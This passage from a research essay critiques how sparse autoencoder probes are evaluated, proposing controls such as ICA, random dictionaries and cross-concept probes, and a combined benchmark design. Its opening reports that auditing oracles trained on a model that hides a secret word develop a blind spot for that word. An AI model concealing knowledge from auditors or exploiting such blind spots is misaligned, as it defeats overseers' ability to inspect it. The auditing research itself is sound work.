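| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

This blind spot appears only in oracles trained on a model that hides the word, so the ordinary oracle does not have it. The differences were also smaller for copies trained to refuse any request for the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

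Bersia and Gaintseva could still recover the hidden word by fitting a linear probe to the oracle's own activations, even though the oracle did not give the word in its answer. One plausible reason is that traces of "leaf" were present in the training activations whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore them. This failure is worrying for model auditors, because training an oracle on the model under suspicion seems like a sensible precaution.

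An average over concepts could easily hide a blind spot for one of them. If an oracle names 99 words with 71% accuracy and one word with 35% accuracy, its average is 70.6%, which is indistinguishable from that of an oracle with no blind spot. Experimenters should therefore publish the score for every concept and test each on enough texts to tell a real failure from bad luck. These scores will reveal the blind spot only if the affected concept is on the test list, and a random draw of 100 concepts from 16,000 would miss any particular one more than 99% of the time.

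## What a win could be credited to

Suppose that an SAE probe with 16 labels beats every baseline on concepts its developers had never seen. Its supporters will probably say that it won because the dictionary contains the features the model really uses. Their argument has three steps:

1. The method needs fewer labels than usual, or handles new concepts.
2. Supervised learners with the same resources do not.
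3. Therefore, the gain comes from having found the model's real features.

So far, HyperSteer and FLAS satisfy step 1 by handling new concepts well, but they are supervised learners, so their success doesn't support this argument. SAE probes have shown no average advantage at any label budget. The argument therefore applies mostly to future wins, though experimenters can already test it.

Step 2 depends on what counts as the same resources. An SAE trains on far more text than a dense probe ever sees, and it gives a classifier tens of thousands of inputs to choose from. Either could help even if none of those inputs is a real feature. Each rival explanation needs its own control, a comparison that isolates the suspected cause:

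| What might explain the win | Control |
|---|---|
| The model's own activations already separate the concept | Dense probe or difference-in-means on the same activations |
| Extra unlabeled text | PCA, or another unsupervised basis, fitted to the same text |
| A wide choice of inputs | Untrained random dictionary of the same size |
| Labels from other concepts | Probe with cross-concept training on those labels |
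| The classifier's capacity to memorize | The same classifier on a task with random labels |

Most studies already include a dense probe. If it matches the SAE probe when both are trained on the same labels, the activations were enough, and the dictionary added nothing to detection. The remaining controls are less common.

### Extra unlabeled text

Kantamneni and colleagues included a probe on principal components, but they never used more components than training examples. This suggests they fitted PCA to the labeled texts alone. If so, with 16 labels the probe had at most 16 components and no benefit from extra text. A proper control would fit PCA to the text the SAE trained on.

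PCA is also a fairly weak rival, because the directions along which activations vary most need not match concepts. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) revive a stronger rival, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then searches for directions along which the distribution of values is least like a bell curve, for example because the values are near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

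ICA was fitted to one million activations per layer, while the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models, trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. ICA was still competitive with public SAEs at sparse probing (fitting a probe to a few selected inputs), and it consistently beat PCA. So if an SAE beats a dense probe but not ICA, a classical method can get the same advantage from thousands of times less text.

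A tie with ICA would not rule out real features, since both methods might have found them. Liu and Han report that many ICA directions line up with SAE latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the tenth principal component followed much the same pattern as the SAE's latents. This suggests that the pattern is in the model's representation and was not created by the SAE. The agreement was only partial, because PCA merged two kinds of activity that the SAE kept apart.

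### A wide choice of inputs

A random dictionary replaces the SAE's trained encoder with a matrix $R$ of random directions:

$$z = \max(0,\ R\,h)$$

A dictionary of random directions could detect a concept because, with enough directions, some will point roughly toward it. How close they get depends on the number of dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of the smaller Gemma model's activations, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given direction (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). If the activations vary in just 50 dimensions, the best match rises to about 0.55. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so random dictionaries could work fairly well.

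Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. The table gives the accuracy of probes on one type of SAE, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Version | Best single latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.692 | 0.797 |
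| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that these baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. With three runs of each version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 sparse-probing comparisons. Freezing only the decoder also lets the encoder learn from 500 million tokens, so the version with a random encoder is the closest to an untrained dictionary. With a single latent, that version still achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Their conclusion that a dictionary's size alone can inflate its probing scores therefore seems right.

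*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used this control on medical texts and got a result more favorable to SAEs. The SAE has 65,536 latents for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the random dictionary has as many directions. A third basis is the model's 4,096 individual neurons, meaning the positive part of each activation entry.

The first test used 1,000 clinical trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes of the entry criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen used half of the trials to pick the best single input from each basis and the other half to score it. The second test used a probe fitted on many inputs to predict whether a trial would be completed or stopped early. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%.

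| Basis | Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | Mean F1 | Accuracy on trial completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 58 | 0.399 | 64.8% |
| Random directions | 19 | 0.221 | 62.9% |
| Neurons | 5 | 0.137 | 56.9% |

The SAE detected three times as many attributes as the random dictionary, so its size does not explain its success at finding single inputs that match concepts. But it led the random dictionary by only 1.8 points after rounding in predicting completion, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.9. This slightly overstates the lead, because the SAE probe's score falls to 64.0% when it is fitted by the same procedure as the random one. In predicting how many participants a trial would enroll, the SAE probe beat 107 random directions but not 408.

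These results fit together if a learned dictionary helps mainly when a method can use only a few inputs. A probe that combines hundreds of random directions can make up for how poorly each one matches the concept. With very few labels, a probe cannot reliably set hundreds of weights, so the attribute result suggests that SAEs may help at small budgets. But Shen used 500 labeled trials to pick each input, so the result doesn't measure performance at small budgets. The attribute test also compares the SAE with single neurons, while a dense probe could combine all 4,096. In the prediction tasks, a dense probe did as well as a probe on the SAE's continuous values, with 70.4% against 69.3% on completion.

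### Labels from other concepts

A held-out-concept test lets developers tune their methods on as many other concepts as they like. If an SAE method uses the labels for those concepts to choose its layer, dictionary and selection rule, the methods it is compared with should be able to learn from them too.

A simple way to do this is to compute the difference-in-means direction for each development concept and keep the 50 directions along which they vary most. With these as the columns of a matrix $U$, a probe for a new concept has the weights

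$$w = U\beta$$

and the new labels only have to determine the 50 numbers in $\beta$, instead of thousands of separate weights. This probe knows where concept directions usually lie but has no dictionary and no named features. If it matches the SAE probe, then knowing roughly where to look is enough to save labels.

HyperSteer and FLAS can serve as the control for methods that start from a description. They show how well a method can perform using labels from other concepts when it isn't designed to identify features.

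### Capacity to memorize

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, in which a probe has to memorize a random tag for each word. Their measure is selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

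Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the check on a probe's capacity. They have known problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task for every word it has seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So the control score depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words from the activations.

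Memorization should matter much less at small label budgets. On a yes-or-no version of the task, a probe can do no better than guess on words missing from its training examples. If a fraction $c$ of the test words appeared in training, its accuracy is at most about

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If 16 labeled words cover 5% of the test words, a probe that memorizes their labels and guesses between two equally likely labels for the rest will be right about 52.5% of the time. Probes that do much better than that on a real concept must have learned something that carries over to new words. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, which is expected if rules take fewer examples to learn than random tags. On a harder grammatical task, training on fewer sentences mostly lowered accuracy. A label budget is therefore a partial control for capacity,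 and random-label tasks are most useful at large label budgets.

### Features of the text or of the model

An SAE that beat all of these controls would have learned something useful that its rivals lack. Step 3 would still have a gap, because a useful direction may not be one of the model's real features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared explained variance with feature recovery, using synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An SAE that recovers only common features may therefore still win on common concepts.

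They also cite earlier work in which SAEs found features in language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any meaningful features probably reflect patterns in the text. An SAE trained on a randomized copy of the model would therefore be a useful extra control. If it saved as many labels as the ordinary SAE, the savings would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

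### Whether reading the latents helped

People can read descriptions of SAE latents but not the weights of a dense probe. This readability is much of the appeal of SAEs, but a method can use latents without anyone reading their descriptions, as SAE-A does.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether descriptions could make SAE probes more reliable on shifted data. They took the eight latents that best separated the classes in each of three datasets and had one language model describe them. Another language model ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put latents that looked spurious last. They then compared a probe on all eight latents with a probe on only the top-ranked one:

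| Dataset | How the test texts differed | Change in ROC AUC after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | Translated into French | +0.024 |
| Logical entailment | More extreme examples | +0.052 |
| Politicians among historical figures | Altered names or cartoon characters | Probably −0.077 |

The paper's main text says that the score for politicians "increases by 0.077" after pruning. This must be an error, because the paper then concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the caption of the matching figure says that one dataset did not improve. If the change is instead a decrease of 0.077, the three changes average almost exactly zero.

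Even the gain on "living room" may not have come from reading the latents' descriptions. The top-ranked latent, described as mentions of living rooms or parlors, also had a perfect ROC AUC on the English validation texts, higher than any of the other seven. Picking the latent with the best validation score would therefore have produced the same probe. On the French texts, the lowest-ranked latent, which supposedly detects laboratory equipment, had the highest ROC AUC, at 0.648 against 0.640 for the top-ranked one. The rank correlation between relevance and performance in French is only 0.17 across all eight latents, but 0.75 without the laboratory latent, which may have done well by chance or because of a quirk in the test set.

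A better experiment would shuffle the descriptions among the latents and repeat the ranking. If the probe did just as well with the wrong descriptions, reading the correct ones had not helped.

Shen's main experiment, which gives a language model written evidence about each clinical trial, provides somewhat better evidence. The written evidence lists the concepts the SAE found and how past trials with each concept ended. On trial completion, the language model scored 61.0% alone, 59.4% with only the concepts' names and descriptions, 65.7% with only the SAE probe's prediction, and 71.2% with the full evidence. Readable evidence seems to help more than a bare prediction. But the version that scored 71.2% also listed the outcomes of the four most similar past trials, which could help even if the concept names were nonsense. It was also the best of several versions scored on the same test trials.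 Shuffling the names while keeping everything else the same would be informative here too.

This evidence did not save many labels. When it came from 750 labeled trials instead of 6,000, the language model scored only 2.6 points higher with it than alone, and the interval included zero.

Reading what a latent responds to has been more useful for finding faults in datasets. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent distinguished machine-written text from human text with a ROC AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space, so a detector could succeed without recognizing machine writing. The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not reveal this, so the team had to look at the texts that activated the latent. They later found the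 same flaw by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it was most active.

The SAE still made the work easier, because tools for browsing latents already existed. It might also reveal several flaws at once, while a single probe tends to show only the most important one. Kantamneni and Engels therefore suggest that a benchmark could limit the time for interpretability work instead of the number of labels, and they think SAEs might win it.

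An experimenter could run such a test by planting flaws in datasets, giving each analyst two hours, and counting how many flaws they find. Some analysts would get an SAE dictionary with its browser, and others an ordinary probe with an equally convenient browser. A third group should get a random dictionary in the SAE's browser, since otherwise an SAE win might be due to good software. If the analysts are language models, the limit could be on computation instead of hours. This test seems closer to what people want from interpretability than detecting baseball with 16 labels, but differences between analysts would probably make it noisier.

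### Few-shot learning and understanding

A more basic objection to both protocols is that a method can be sample-efficient without helping anyone understand the model. It can learn the concept of baseball from four examples, for instance, without showing how the model represents baseball or what it does with that information. If researchers compete on curve area, they will add whatever raises it, such as training the dictionary on labeled concepts or combining it with a dense probe. The winners will be good few-shot learners, and any resemblance to interpretability may be left over from the methods they were built from. HyperSteer is an example of where this could lead. It does well on new concepts but begins as a copy of Gemma, so it's presumably about as hard to understand as the model it steers.

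This is a strong argument against using label-budget curves as a training target or as the main ranking of interpretability methods. It is a weaker argument against running the tests at all, because an advantage that remains under matched controls is a kind of evidence that few other tests provide.

A partly random dictionary can easily pass the usual tests of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict which texts activate the latent. A trained SAE scored 0.90, and one whose decoder stayed close to random directions scored 0.88. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the partly random one scored 0.73. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary's directions are right. A win over ICA, a random dictionary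 and a cross-concept probe would at least rule out several simpler explanations.

### A design that combines the protocols

An experiment could cross label budgets with held-out concepts and include all of these controls:

1. The experimenter draws 400 concepts from a source unrelated to any dictionary, such as the tags on a forum, and groups similar ones. Whole groups go into either a development set or a held-out set, with about 200 concepts in each.
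2. Developers tune the SAE probe and every control on the development concepts, with the same limit on time and computation. Kantamneni and colleagues stress that baselines deserve as much effort as the new method. The developers then freeze everything.
3. For each held-out concept, the experimenter reveals 4, 16, 64 and 256 labeled texts in nested sets, repeats this with five random draws, and gives every method the same texts. All tuning stays within the budget.
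4. Every method gets a score on the same 500 test texts per concept. A prompted language model without labels provides the baseline.
5. The experimenter repeats the test with random labels and, if any method reads descriptions, with shuffled descriptions.

This takes up to about 356,000 labels for the held-out concepts, because each concept needs 500 test texts and five draws of 256. Forum users have already supplied these labels by tagging their posts, but they forget some tags, so people should check a sample. Running the test takes little compute because the model processes each text only once.

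The main result would be the SAE probe's lead over its strongest rival. If $a_{\text{SAE},c}(n)$ is its score on concept $c$ with $n$ labels, and $k$ is the control that did best on the development concepts at that budget, the average lead over $m$ held-out concepts is

$$G(n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\bigl[a_{\text{SAE},c}(n) - a_{k,c}(n)\bigr]$$

Choosing $k$ on the held-out concepts instead would reward luck and make the SAE look worse than it is.

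These invented scores show how the controls can change the conclusion:

| Method | 4 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels | 256 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dense probe | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ICA probe | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Random dictionary | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Cross-concept probe | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With 16 labels, the SAE probe beats the dense probe by 0.06, ICA by 0.03, and the cross-concept probe by 0.01. The lead over the dense probe would look like a clear success in most papers. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.07 across concepts, the 95% margin for 200 concepts is about 0.01, as large as the lead over the cross-concept probe. A team that already had labels for other concepts would gain almost nothing from this SAE, but a team without them might still want it, since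 it would have learned from unlabeled text roughly what the cross-concept probe needed 200 labeled concepts to learn.

If the SAE probe kept a clear lead over every control, the experimenter could then steer the model with the latents the probe had selected, using a strength fixed on the development concepts, and do the same with directions from the dense probe and the random dictionary. Successful steering would show that changing a latent affects what the model writes, which can't be concluded from good detection because a latent can accompany a concept without influencing the output. If the SAE's latents were better at both detection and steering, on concepts that nobody had used to choose them, the claim that the dictionary had found some of the model's real features would be much more convincing.
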